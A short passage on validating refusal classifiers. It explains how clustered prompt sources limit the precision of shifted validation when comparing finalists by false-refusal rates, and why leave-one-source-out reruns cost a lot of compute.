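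Shifted validation is better at ruling out bad finalists than at ranking close ones. If the split has eight sources of 50 prompts each and two finalists differ on 10% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.9 points when the correlation within sources is 0.05 and 5.2 points when it is 0.2. A split of this size is precise enough to reject a finalist that adds 15 points of false refusals on new topics, but not to choose between two finalists that are 2 points apart.

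A team with too few sources to split into two groups could leave out each source in turn and rerun the whole search. This estimates how well its tuning method transfers, but each rerun may choose a different configuration, so it doesn't test the configuration the team will deploy. It also requires a full search for every source. Fomin's simplest classifiers train in minutes, but a prompt search that calls a language model thousands of times would take much more compute to repeat.
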